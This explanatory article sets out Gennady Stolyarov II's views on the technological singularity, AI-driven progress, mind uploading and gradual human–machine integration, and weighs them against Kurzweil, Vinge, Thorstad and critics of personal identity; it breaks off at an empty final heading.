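# Gennady Stolyarov II on the technological singularity and the integration of humans with AI

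## Who Stolyarov is and what the singularity means

Gennady Stolyarov II is an American actuary and writer who has chaired the U.S. Transhumanist Party since November 2016. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists also expect a technological singularity, a period in which technology changes so fast, usually because of smarter-than-human AI, that life afterwards is hard to foresee. Stolyarov largely agrees, but he disagrees with the idea's best-known advocates about how the singularity will happen and what a living person would need to survive it.

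### An actuary against death

Born in Minsk in 1987, Stolyarov studied economics, mathematics and German at Hillsdale College in Michigan and now lives in Carson City, Nevada. Lifeboat Foundation's *Gennady Stolyarov II*, the fullest current biography, lists more than sixteen years of work in actuarial science and insurance regulation. Reporters have quoted him as a lead actuary at Nevada's Division of Insurance, where he worked on property and casualty insurance rather than life insurance. Since 2002, when he was in his mid-teens, he has edited *The Rational Argumentator*, an online magazine that carries most of his essays. He has also published a science-fiction novel, a philosophical treatise and a 473-page study guide for actuarial exams. He is treasurer of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey co-founded to pursue therapies that reverse biological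 ageing.

He is best known for *Death Is Wrong* (2013), a children's book in which he presents death as an enemy to fight with medicine, science and technology. A crowdfunding campaign the next year paid for more than 1,000 free copies, which went to children in 14 countries. Joelle Renstrom, writing for Slate, called the book creepy and worried that children would grow up afraid of both death and failing to fix it. Leanne Butkovic of Fast Company reported that transhumanists had received the book warmly and thought its themes would resonate with adults.

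His interest in AI follows from the same aim. "It would be wonderful to get to a world where all death is optional," he told BBC Future in 2014. He objects only to death that nobody chose, which he regards as a technical problem that money and labour can solve. AI is one of several medical tools he expected to solve it, along with nanotechnology, robotics and cell-level repair of the body, according to a 2019 interview he gave to the outlet OZY.

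Stolyarov also puts medicine first because he does not expect to survive as software, as some futurists hope to. In his *Review of Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind"*, he denies that a copy of his mind would be him and concludes that extending the life of the body a person already has "remains crucial". A singularity that arrives after someone's death would therefore do that person no good, so the speed of research and anything that slows it matter a great deal.

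### The party and its three voices

Zoltan Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party on 7 October 2014 and became its presidential candidate for 2016. As quoted in Scientific American's *Turned off by Trump and Clinton?*, he proposed spending money on wars against cancer, heart disease and diabetes instead of wars abroad. He was not on the ballot in any state, and two states recorded a combined 95 write-in votes for him. Stolyarov then took over the party, gave it a new constitution and put its platform to a series of member votes.

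The U.S. Transhumanist Party had close to 880 members in May 2018, according to the New York Times, and more than 4,800 by January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation biography. It has grown fast but is still very small, and its membership overstates its electoral strength because joining is free and open to people in any country. Of the first 1,000 members, 296 could not vote in the United States. The party's 2024 presidential nominee, Tom Ross, was not on the ballot in any state. According to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin* (2026), the party had five active candidates that April, the largest slate in its history. The two newest were endorsements of a Green Party candidate and an independent. Stolyarov reaches people mainly as a writer and host, rather than through the party's results in elections.

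Stolyarov is both the Transhumanist Party's chairman and an author, so readers can easily mistake the party's positions for his own. The party has three Core Ideals: significant life extension through science and technology; a culture and politics informed by reason, science and secular values; and the use of science, technology and rational discourse to reduce existential risks (risks of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). The party also has a platform, which ranks below these ideals and whose planks members adopt by electronic ballot.

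Stolyarov often writes texts that apply the party's platform, and his name on such a text does not make it a statement of his personal beliefs. For example, in *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions on 2024 Nevada Ballot Questions*, a guide to state ballot measures, Stolyarov (2024) strongly supports ranked-choice voting and cites the platform section that requires it. He keeps the party neutral on abortion because its members disagree.

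The party streams a weekly conversation called the Virtual Enlightenment Salon, where guests present their own forecasts. *U.S. Transhumanist Party Virtual Enlightenment Salon with the OmniFuturists* (Stolyarov, DiVerde and colleagues, 2024) is the announcement for a January 2024 episode in which eight contributors to a book on the "Economic Singularity" presented their chapters. They meant a possible wave of unemployment caused by technology, which is not one of the usual senses of "singularity". In February 2026, George J. Chanos, a former attorney general of Nevada, analysed great-power rivalry as a race to artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. That episode appears in the same podcast listing as the U.S. Transhumanist Party's *Pete Karas* (2026). Neither episode is evidence of what Stolyarov himself believes about AI.

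### Three meanings of the singularity

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. Futurists borrowed it for several distinct claims. LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, sorts these claims into three schools, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil advocates the most popular view, accelerating change. He argues that information technology grows exponentially, citing trends such as the falling cost of computing, so the next twenty years will bring more change than the last twenty. People tend to expect about the same amount. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 definition of the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life.

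Ray Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website. He predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines they have made, which he calls the singularity. He repeated both dates in a 2024 book. He also holds that the trend behind them, his "law of accelerating returns", makes the outcome inevitable.

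An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity that keeps doubling grows a billionfold in thirty doublings, but it is still finite on every date. Kurzweil's 2045 is therefore the year by which he expects the curve to be high enough to change everything.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on knowledge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his reasoning does not depend on the date. He argued that predicting what an agent will do requires being at least as clever as the agent. Human minds have produced all technical progress until now, so other people could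 make some sense of where it was heading. Ordinary forecasting stops working once something smarter does the inventing, whether that is an AI or a person with a computer wired to the brain. Later writers compare this to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing.

The oldest of the three is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one, which can design a better one still. A simple model of this process can produce a real mathematical singularity. If the level of machine intelligence, I, improves at a rate kI, in proportion to its current level, it grows exponentially. Now suppose that smarter machines are also better at finding improvements, so that the rate is kI². Then I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t), where I₀ is the starting level, and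 intelligence becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kI₀). Physical limits would slow the growth well before that. People who disagree about whether an explosion would be sudden mostly disagree about which of these two rates is more realistic.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea its most careful defence. He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI that surpasses humans, and then to AI that far surpasses them. According to LessWrong's summary, the first of these steps needs an extensible method, which is a way of building intelligence that can be improved further after it first succeeds. Without one, a machine as clever as its makers might be no more able than they are to build a cleverer one. LessWrong also points out that people with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains could start the same cycle of improvement.

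### Which meaning is Stolyarov's

Stolyarov's writing is closest to the accelerating-change view of the singularity, except that he does not treat the change as inevitable. In his review of Kurzweil's 2012 book, he finds the account of the human mind as layers of pattern recognition persuasive. He thinks an artificial system could in principle think in all the ways humans do, provided it could teach itself new methods of learning. Without assuming that Kurzweil's timetable is right, he says that if human-like AI arrives when Kurzweil predicts, questions about how to treat such minds will become pressing.

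At the end of the review, Stolyarov openly breaks with Kurzweil. "I do not consider the advances of technology to be inevitable or unstoppable," he writes, adding that every movement along an exponential curve comes from a deliberate push by people using the machines they have already built. Kurzweil treats the curve as a law that lets forecasters predict dates, while Stolyarov thinks it reflects human effort, which can slacken. This view also helps explain why someone who expects so much from technology spends his time running a political party. In his 2022 essay *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, he applies the idea to recent history, writing that the world was on the verge of a "Transhuman Era" around 2015 before political conflict, the pandemic and war derailed it.

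"Transhuman Era" is his own name for the coming age in which emerging technologies make people far more prosperous, capable and long-lived. Neither the review nor the 2022 essay contains the word "singularity". In the 2022 essay he predicts that the era's inhabitants will be too prosperous and enlightened to tolerate a risk of extinction, and that they will build defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes. He could hardly predict this much if he took literally Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which the future is unknowable.

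The only direct quotation from Stolyarov on the intelligence explosion appears in *The Singularity*, an undated Lifeboat Foundation post by a podcast host. Stolyarov had told the host that the explosion would not come from a "sharp delineation between humans and AI". The host also describes a long, messy braid of tools, augmentation and institutions, but that is the host's interpretation. Stolyarov rejects the idea that machines will be separate from people and race ahead of them. He does not clearly reject the feedback loop, which could also involve people who have joined themselves to machines, so this evidence leaves it uncertain how far he expects growth to feed on itself.

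### What the record consists of

AI is seldom Stolyarov's main subject, and any account of his views on it relies mostly on a few short texts. Apart from the review and the 2022 essay, the most useful is "How Can I Live Forever?" (2010), on what makes someone the same person over time. His comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, probably his most contestable claim, takes up three sentences in a list of ten points in the 2022 essay. Of the ten resolutions he proposed to humankind for the 2020s, which include a Moon base and cures for every cancer, only the one on partly self-driving vehicles concerns machine intelligence. His conference slides from September 2023, *What Needs to Happen to Save Civilization by 2025* (Stolyarov, 2023), deal with nuclear war and COVID-19 and do not mention AI. *Overcoming Polarization Through Transhumanism* (Stolyarov, 2024), from a year later, is about political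 division.

Press interviews with Stolyarov add a few short quotes, usually about lifespan, while the recorded conversations are far longer. In *Transhumanist Party Chairman Gennady Stolyarov II*, Danaylov (2018) talked with him for three hours on topics that included the singularity and "hard vs soft take-off", which is whether AI would go from human level to far beyond it abruptly or over many years. At least one podcast from 2024 or later covers the singularity again in light of the current AI boom. These conversations are looser than essays and harder to check, and much of what he has said about AI may exist only there.

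Stolyarov's main written statements on AI date from 2022 or earlier, before the systems that now dominate the subject existed. A non-exhaustive search found nothing he wrote about AI or the singularity in 2025 or 2026, though he is still publicly active. In February and March 2026, the U.S. Transhumanist Party listed him as a panellist in a discussion with a longevity investor and as the narrator of texts by Julian Huxley, who formulated transhumanism as a worldview in 1951, and by the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote of indefinite life extension in 1794.

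## How he expects the transition to unfold

Stolyarov's forecast is mostly about politics. In *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, he blamed the delay of the Transhuman Era on extreme polarization between Left and Right from late 2015, then on the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He expected progress to resume if the world avoided nuclear war. The "Great Filter" is a hypothetical barrier that few civilizations survive, which would explain why nobody has found signs of other civilizations.

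### What went wrong after 2015

Stolyarov does not say which technologies he had in mind for 2015 or how close each was, so the starting point of the forecast is hard to check. His disappointment predates the pandemic. In a message recorded on New Year's Eve 2019, he called the 2010s "The Crazy Years", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and admitted he had hoped humankind would be further along.

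He thinks the setbacks helped a "legacy ruling elite" that new technology would make obsolete, and that this elite used each crisis to turn ordinary people and innovators against one another. In his conference slides from September 2024, Stolyarov again accused a power elite of setting half the population against the other half, or against a foreign enemy, to distract from its own policies. In neither text does he name the elite's members or offer evidence that they acted on purpose. His forecast doesn't depend on the elite's involvement, though, because polarization, disease and war could slow research no matter who benefits.

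In the abstract of his book chapter *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, Stolyarov (2019) blames most of society's problems on scarcity of material resources and time, and expects emerging technologies to relieve much of it. His 2024 slides list scarcity among the causes of polarization and automated production as the route to "radical abundance". Together these claims describe a loop in which scarcity makes people easier to divide, division slows technology, and slow technology keeps goods scarce. The loop could also run the other way, with abundance calming politics and calmer politics speeding up research.

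In 2022 Stolyarov thought a narrow escape from nuclear war might reverse the loop. He hoped the shock would discredit the Cold War mentality, militant nationalism and Left-Right polarization, much as the Second World War had discredited certain ideologies. He wrote that it was "only because of those mindsets" that humanity had not already reached the Transhuman Era.

The world got through 2022 without a nuclear war, but the relief he expected did not come. In slides from September 2023, Stolyarov said humanity was still inside the Great Filter and might leave it by March 2025. He got that date by assuming symmetry: the pandemic began in November 2019, and if July 2022 was the midpoint of the danger, the end would come 32 months later. He also set four conditions:

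- a universal cure or vaccine for COVID-19
- a cure for Long COVID
- a negotiated peace in Ukraine
- lower tension between the United States and both Russia and China

If COVID-19 remained a serious threat, he expected at best a decline lasting centuries, with perhaps a new Dark Age by 2450. The vaccine, the Long COVID cure and the peace had all failed to materialize by March 2025.

### How this differs from Kurzweil's acceleration

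According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil noticed in the mid-1980s that the cost of computing was falling even faster than implied by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The article puts the total gain in computing power at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, or a doubling about every 18 months. Kurzweil also came to believe that machine learning systems would soon improve themselves by designing ever more powerful neural networks. If each generation of tools does more of the work of building the next, wars and elections should make little difference to the date, so Kurzweil can name specific years, 2029 and 2045.

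Stolyarov gives no date for the Transhuman Era because, in his account, the pace depends on peace, culture and politics. He raised this concern with Kurzweil in a September 2018 interview at RAAD Fest, a life-extension festival in San Diego. Stolyarov and colleagues list the importance of philosophy, culture and politics in securing the best possible future among the interview's topics.

The record on computing favours Kurzweil, since computing power kept growing throughout those 80 years despite the Cold War, several deep recessions and a pandemic. AI has also advanced very quickly since 2022, even though the polarization that Stolyarov blamed for the delay persisted. He was still warning in 2024 that it was "tearing apart civilization".

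Stolyarov can reasonably reply that the Transhuman Era means longer and richer lives, which better software does not deliver by itself. Medicine and food depend far more on regulators and public acceptance than software does. He cites Florida's ban on lab-grown meat, where politicians did stop a technology. But if that is his defence, his political explanation accounts for medicine and food much better than for AI.

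### His dates and his goals

His most important date is for the removal of any upper limit on the human lifespan. In April 2020 he told Laura Mackenzie of WIRED Middle East that emerging medical technologies would achieve this, and that he hoped it would be possible in 20 to 30 years, or between 2040 and 2050. It is too early to judge that hope, but there is little sign of it being fulfilled yet. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody has reached 120 since.

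One of his forecasts with a nearer date has already failed. In the 2022 essay, he wrote that Vladimir Putin's regime would "atrophy by 2025" if there was no nuclear war in 2022 and the West did not try to overthrow the regime. Putin was still in power at the end of 2025, and Russia was still fighting in Ukraine.

Stolyarov offered the ten resolutions in his *New Decade's Message for the 2020s* as goals for humankind, not as predictions. He chose them so that people could check at the end of the decade whether each had been met. With three years left, four of them stand as follows.

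Nobody has built a base on the Moon. The United States and China both plan to, but no one has walked there since 1972.

No human has gone to Mars. Good launch windows open only about every 26 months, so a crew landing before 2030 would probably have to leave around the end of 2028.

Effective cures for every type of cancer are far off. Doctors can cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia, but pancreatic cancer and glioblastoma, a brain cancer, still kill most patients within a few years.

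The goal is for half of all vehicles on the road to have level 2 autonomy or above. A level 2 car steers and controls its own speed while a human driver keeps watch. Many new cars can do this, but fleets change slowly. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles, and about 90 million new ones are sold each year, so even if every vehicle sold from 2027 to 2029 qualified, they would make up less than a fifth of the total. Most older vehicles don't qualify, so the goal is out of reach worldwide, though a rich country that replaces its cars quickly could come closer.

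He also wanted at least one person to live past 120 again. Only someone who is already about 117 could do so before 2030, so even this modest goal depends on a handful of people.

### AI and jobs

Stolyarov (2017), in *Panel*, summarized his remarks at FreedomFest, a libertarian conference in Las Vegas. He expected the capitalist economy to survive for at least several more decades, because narrow AI "cannot automate away jobs requiring creative human judgment". Narrow AI is software built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays.

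That argument was sound for the systems of 2017, but it assumed that AI would stay narrow. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and they have solved research problems that creative human experts had failed to solve for decades. His conclusion could still hold, but he would need a new argument for it. For example, many jobs combine several kinds of task, and clients or the law may require a person to be responsible.

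In his other remarks, Stolyarov mostly treats AI as an assistant. *Gennady Stolyarov I and Gennady Stolyarov II Discuss the Progress of Information Technology* (Stolyarov and Stolyarov, 2025) is a conversation from January 2019 between him and his grandfather, a pioneer of Soviet computing. The grandfather predicted personal AI assistants that would help people compose music and invent things, and confer with one another. Stolyarov compared them to the secretaries who used to talk before their bosses did. In a paper on music that same year, he hoped that AI would amplify human creativity by closing the gap between a composer's idea and the finished piece.

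For a 2022–2023 Society of Actuaries contest, he also wrote a short story in which a human actuary asks ChatGPT whether a robot could ever join the profession, and ChatGPT answers no. The answer comes from a chatbot in a comic story, so it is weak evidence of what Stolyarov thinks about his own job.

In August 2017 his magazine ran a fuller economic argument by the economist Jonathan Newman, who imagined an island where three people live on coconuts and berries. A robot takes over one man's job and doubles the coconut harvest. The owner now has coconuts to spare, so the displaced man can catch fish and trade them, and all three eat better. Newman concluded that there will always be jobs because human wants never run out.

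David Wood, a British futurist, disputes that the displaced man would find something else to do. In *Disbelieve?* (2024), a post on his blog dw2, he describes an "economic singularity" in which automation creates new kinds of work but machines generally do that work better too. On Newman's island, the robot would also catch the fish. People might still trade with its owner if robots were scarce, but their labour would not necessarily earn enough to live on.

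Wood spoke at the party's January 2024 salon on the subject, which shows Stolyarov's interest in the question but not his agreement with Wood.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives one of the most detailed critiques of the idea of an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving machines would then keep getting smarter at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given enough evidence for it.

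Fast growth often stops. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, but its growth slowed. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the growth of machine intelligence to slow too.

Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than in the people studying it.

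Bottlenecks also limit the overall speedup. If a fraction p of a process runs s times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. When p is nine-tenths, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, however large s becomes. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But this evidence depends on the scale used to measure the gains. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, those odds rise exponentially.

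Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers will build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that it cannot show the pattern would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

Most of these objections apply more to Good and Kurzweil than to Stolyarov, whose forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The point about ideas does apply to his forecast. Thorstad cites figures showing that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. That decline began long before the polarization of 2015. Medical progress may therefore be slow mainly because the remaining problems are hard, and if so, better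 politics would help less than Stolyarov expects.

### The evidence of 2026

AI has recently produced mathematical results that few people expected so soon. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of outside experts accepted it, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

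These results weaken the claim that a new kind of researcher would soon run short of ideas, at least in mathematics. They are less relevant to medicine, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while a treatment for ageing needs years of human trials. They also don't settle whether AI is speeding up its own development.

Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on that point. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment. That fits Stolyarov's view that people have to push technology along the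 curve.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements may be compatible, because if research keeps getting harder, as Thorstad argues, AI could contribute more each year while progress only holds steady. But Kavukcuoglu's remark makes it harder to say that self-improvement has not begun.

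Forecasters outside the labs expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, so they might give earlier dates now. If their original dates are right, AI of that breadth would arrive near the end of the period in which Stolyarov hopes to see unlimited lifespans, and people using more limited systems would have to do most of the medical work.

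## How he expects people to integrate with machines

Stolyarov expects people to join with machines one part at a time and thinks they have already started. He and many of his party's members count people with glasses or dental fillings as transhuman. Phones extend this integration to work that the brain once did. In his review of Kurzweil's book, Stolyarov notes that people now "outsource" many of their own functions, and that smartphones and the cloud hold vast amounts of human memory.

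He expects more of this technology to move inside the body. In his 2019 interview with OZY, he predicted "integration between biological and mechanical or electronic augmentations". An augmentation is any technology that adds to or replaces a human ability or body part. His one condition was continuity, meaning that each new part must fit into the existing organism without interrupting the body's processes. A pacemaker or an artificial hip easily meets that condition. An artificial part of the brain might not, and most of the difficulties in his view arise from that possibility.

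### Patterns and processes

Stolyarov accepts that electronic minds could think as people do, though he considers human thought more varied than Kurzweil allows. Kurzweil wrote that people cannot recite the alphabet backwards without practice, but Stolyarov reports doing it on his first attempt.

Stolyarov and Kurzweil disagree about whether an electronic mind could be the same person as a biological one. Kurzweil imagines a team that scans a sleeping man's brain and builds a conscious duplicate. Both agree that the duplicate is someone else, since the original man still exists. They also agree that a person would survive if artificial parts gradually replaced the biological ones. But gradual replacement could end with a body and brain exactly like the duplicate's. Kurzweil therefore concludes that the duplicate was the same person after all, and that there are now two of him. Stolyarov replies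 that he could never feel what his own duplicate felt, so it would be a different person.

Stolyarov calls Kurzweil's position a "pattern" view, in which a person is an arrangement of information that could exist in more than one place. His own is a "process" view, in which a person depends on the activity of one particular body and that activity must never completely stop. He wants to preserve "I-ness", his word for the direct experience of being oneself and nobody else.

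His fullest account is the 2010 essay "How Can I Live Forever?", which the online magazine Arts & Opinion reprinted as *we're almost there* (2013). He argues that the body exchanges all its atoms within seven years, and that the person survives because only a small fraction changes at any moment. The first claim is overstated, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and keep much of their original DNA. Their other molecules do turn over, so there is a natural precedent for renewing the material inside brain cells, but a much weaker one for replacing the cells.

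Stolyarov concludes from this test that sleep, general anaesthesia and comas all preserve I-ness, because the body keeps running, but that reviving a fully dead body would create a new person with the dead one's memories. He is unsure about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, because it may stop every process in the body. He accepts electronic links that let people share chosen thoughts, as computers share files, but thinks a complete merger of two minds would destroy both.

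### Mind uploading

Mind uploading means reproducing a person's mind on a computer. In *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* (2013), Stolyarov answered Mike Adams, a critic who had equated the two. He wrote that approving of uploading is "neither necessary nor sufficient for being a transhumanist", because people could also extend their lives by repairing the body or adding artificial parts to it. He also thought copying a mind and then killing the body would defeat the purpose for anyone who wants to go on living.

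He saw uses for copies that leave the original unharmed. A backup could restore memories after brain damage. A copy of Archimedes would not bring him back to life, but it could go on inventing things that benefit everyone else.

Stolyarov preferred medical repair and piecemeal augmentation for himself, and gave a prosthetic hand, the bebionic3, as an early example. He contrasted this with Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative, which planned to have a human brain control an artificial body by about 2025 and to move minds into artificial brains by about 2035. Stolyarov expected doctors to learn to maintain the body before anyone could reproduce the brain's internal structure. Nobody met Itskov's 2025 date, but medicine has not learned to stop ageing either, so it is still unclear whether Stolyarov was right about which would come first.

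His site hosts an essay that recommends uploading as protection from superintelligence, but in his own 2013 essay he says only one kind of upload might preserve the person. Artificial neurons would have to replace biological ones gradually, in a structure like the original brain's. They would also have to run continuously, as an analogue system does, instead of switching between "on" and "off" states like a digital computer.

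### Three ways to replace a brain

If surgeons could build artificial brain parts that do exactly what the living tissue does, they could replace 1% of a patient's brain each month for 100 months, replace the whole brain in an hour, or scan the brain, destroy it and run the scan on a computer. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the gradual method would replace an average of about 330 neurons a second, and the one-hour method about 24 million a second.

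The monthly procedure can pass Stolyarov's test only if each new part first works alongside the old tissue, so that the brain can integrate its contents with the new part before surgeons remove anything. The parts may also have to be analogue. Stolyarov allowed for a "fully electronic brain" without that restriction in his 2010 essay, and in the 2013 essay he does not explain why very fast digital steps would break continuity when neurons themselves mostly either fire or stay silent.

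His test gives no clear answer for the one-hour procedure. If the surgeons take out the old brain and put in a new one, he says the person is lost, even if the heart keeps beating throughout. That implies that the brain's activity has to carry over. But the surgeons might instead replace the brain in tiny pieces, each taking over from living tissue. He sets no minimum time for this, and in his review of Kurzweil he concedes that the permissible amount of interruption is "open to debate".

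Stolyarov thinks scanning and destruction would kill the patient, even if the computer then held a conscious being with all the patient's memories.

### Whether speed can matter

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently accept the monthly procedure and reject the scan. They assume that every procedure produces the same artificial brain, atom for atom. Then they imagine an intermediate procedure in which an artificial neuron settles beside each biological one and learns its behaviour, until the flip of a switch makes all the artificial neurons take over at once.

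The switch differs from the scan mainly in how far a neuron's function moves, which is less than a tenth of a millimetre when the switch flips and perhaps a few metres when technicians build the new brain across the room. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive the shorter move but die once the distance passes some point between the two.

The switch differs from slow replacement only in speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days already means replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means a million. They again see no principled cutoff. They also reject the idea that survival fades gradually as the speed rises, because two identical brains would then contain different shares of the original person. They conclude that slow replacement and scanning either both preserve the person or both fail, and they think both succeed.

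Stolyarov does not answer this argument in his essays, but his process view supports a possible reply. An identical end product would be decisive only if a person were a pattern, which he denies. In slow replacement, every new part works with living tissue before it takes over, while a scanned copy never works with that tissue. Speed would matter only because a brain needs time to integrate a new part, and neuroscientists could in principle measure how much time it needs.

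With this reply, he would probably have to say that the patient dies when the switch flips, although no test could ever detect the loss. His test also implies that if the surgeons kept all the tissue they removed and later rebuilt the old brain from it, the patient would be the one with the artificial brain, and the person with the rebuilt brain would be someone new.

### A bet on consciousness

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) sets identity aside and asks whether the procedure would be worth the risk. He starts from John Searle's argument that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, an electronic brain could talk and act like its owner while experiencing nothing. Agar argues that even a 20% chance that Searle is right makes uploading irrational, because people who refuse it can still have long lives and more modest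 enhancements.

If life with a biological brain is worth 1 and death is worth 0, uploading with an 80% chance of success is a good bet only if a successful upload is worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. Agar doubts that most people would value it that highly, just as most people would not find $100 million a hundred times better than $1 million. Someone who expected an uploaded life to be far longer or richer could reasonably disagree.

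Agar's argument also covers gradual replacement. He counts a series of replacements as uploading once electronics, rather than the biological brain, mainly support the person's mind. He would therefore accept an artificial part for processing vision but stop the monthly procedure well before the end. Gradual replacement might also hide the damage, since patients could keep performing every task while their experience faded.

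Stolyarov could accept most of this. He already prefers repair to uploading, and his example of brain tissue to remove is tissue that is diseased or irreparably damaged. Agar makes a similar exception for people who are dying anyway. Both also expect the kind of bodily repair de Grey advocates to arrive before uploading.

### The personal-identity dilemma

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) questions whether transhumanists can coherently want what they say they want. He builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two views of survival. In the intuitive view, a future person either is you or is not, and this is a fact beyond any physical or psychological similarity. In the revisionary view, survival consists only of physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees. Parfit argued that if the revisionary view is true, your own survival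 does not matter in the way you think it does.

Weir accuses transhumanists of relying on the intuitive view when they call death a tragedy, and on the revisionary view when they promise that an upload will be you.

Stolyarov avoids part of the charge because he doesn't consider uploading a way to survive. But physical continuity also comes in degrees, as his uncertainty about interruptions shows. There may be no fact about whether the patient survives a one-hour replacement, which is awkward for someone who treats I-ness as the thing most worth saving.

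Weir also disputes the usual argument for gradual replacement. Chalmers argues that a person would survive the replacement of 1% of the brain, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people unnoticed. Each later step is just like the first, he reasons, so the person would survive them all. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced with Lego. Silicon parts, unlike Lego, would do the brain's work, but assuming that this is enough to preserve the person takes for granted what Chalmers set out to prove.

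Stolyarov could best reply by admitting that nobody knows where the boundary lies and staying far from it, though this is again a reconstruction. People would replace only failing tissue, in small amounts. Weir says that both views favour changing human nature as little as possible, and he leaves open how far his argument applies to moderate transhumanists. But such caution fits poorly with the hope in the 2010 essay that people could enhance their abilities "without bound".

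### Diversity or hierarchy

Stolyarov told BBC Future in 2014 that he did not expect augmentation to divide people into castes, with augmented people at the top and everyone else at the bottom. He said people would choose to extend different abilities, and that "a thousand augmented flowers will bloom" if society widely accepts the technology.

People may well choose different augmentations, but a hierarchy could still form because some abilities, such as faster learning, are useful in almost every job, and the rich could buy them first. Agar adds that a fair settlement between enhanced and unenhanced people might last if the gap stayed moderate, but probably not if one group's powers grew exponentially.

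The sociologist James Hughes, also a transhumanist, is more worried about who owns the technology. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (October 2026), the text of a speech in London, he warned that without democratic mobilization and regulation, innovation "inevitably concentrates power, exacerbates inequality, and risks catastrophic harms". He blamed corporate ownership and monopolies, and said the same tools could serve democratic ends. The word "inevitably" goes too far, since vaccines and mobile phones have reached billions of poor people, although a few companies can still control a device that billions own.

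That control matters more when the device is inside someone's body. After the American company Second Sight ran short of money in 2020, more than 350 people with its retinal implants could no longer count on repairs or upgrades.

The Nevada Transhumanist Party's *Constitution and Bylaws* partly answers Hughes by calling for an unconditional basic income for all citizens in place of existing welfare programmes. That could help poorer people buy augmentations, but it would not give them any say over the manufacturers.

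### Rights for artificial beings

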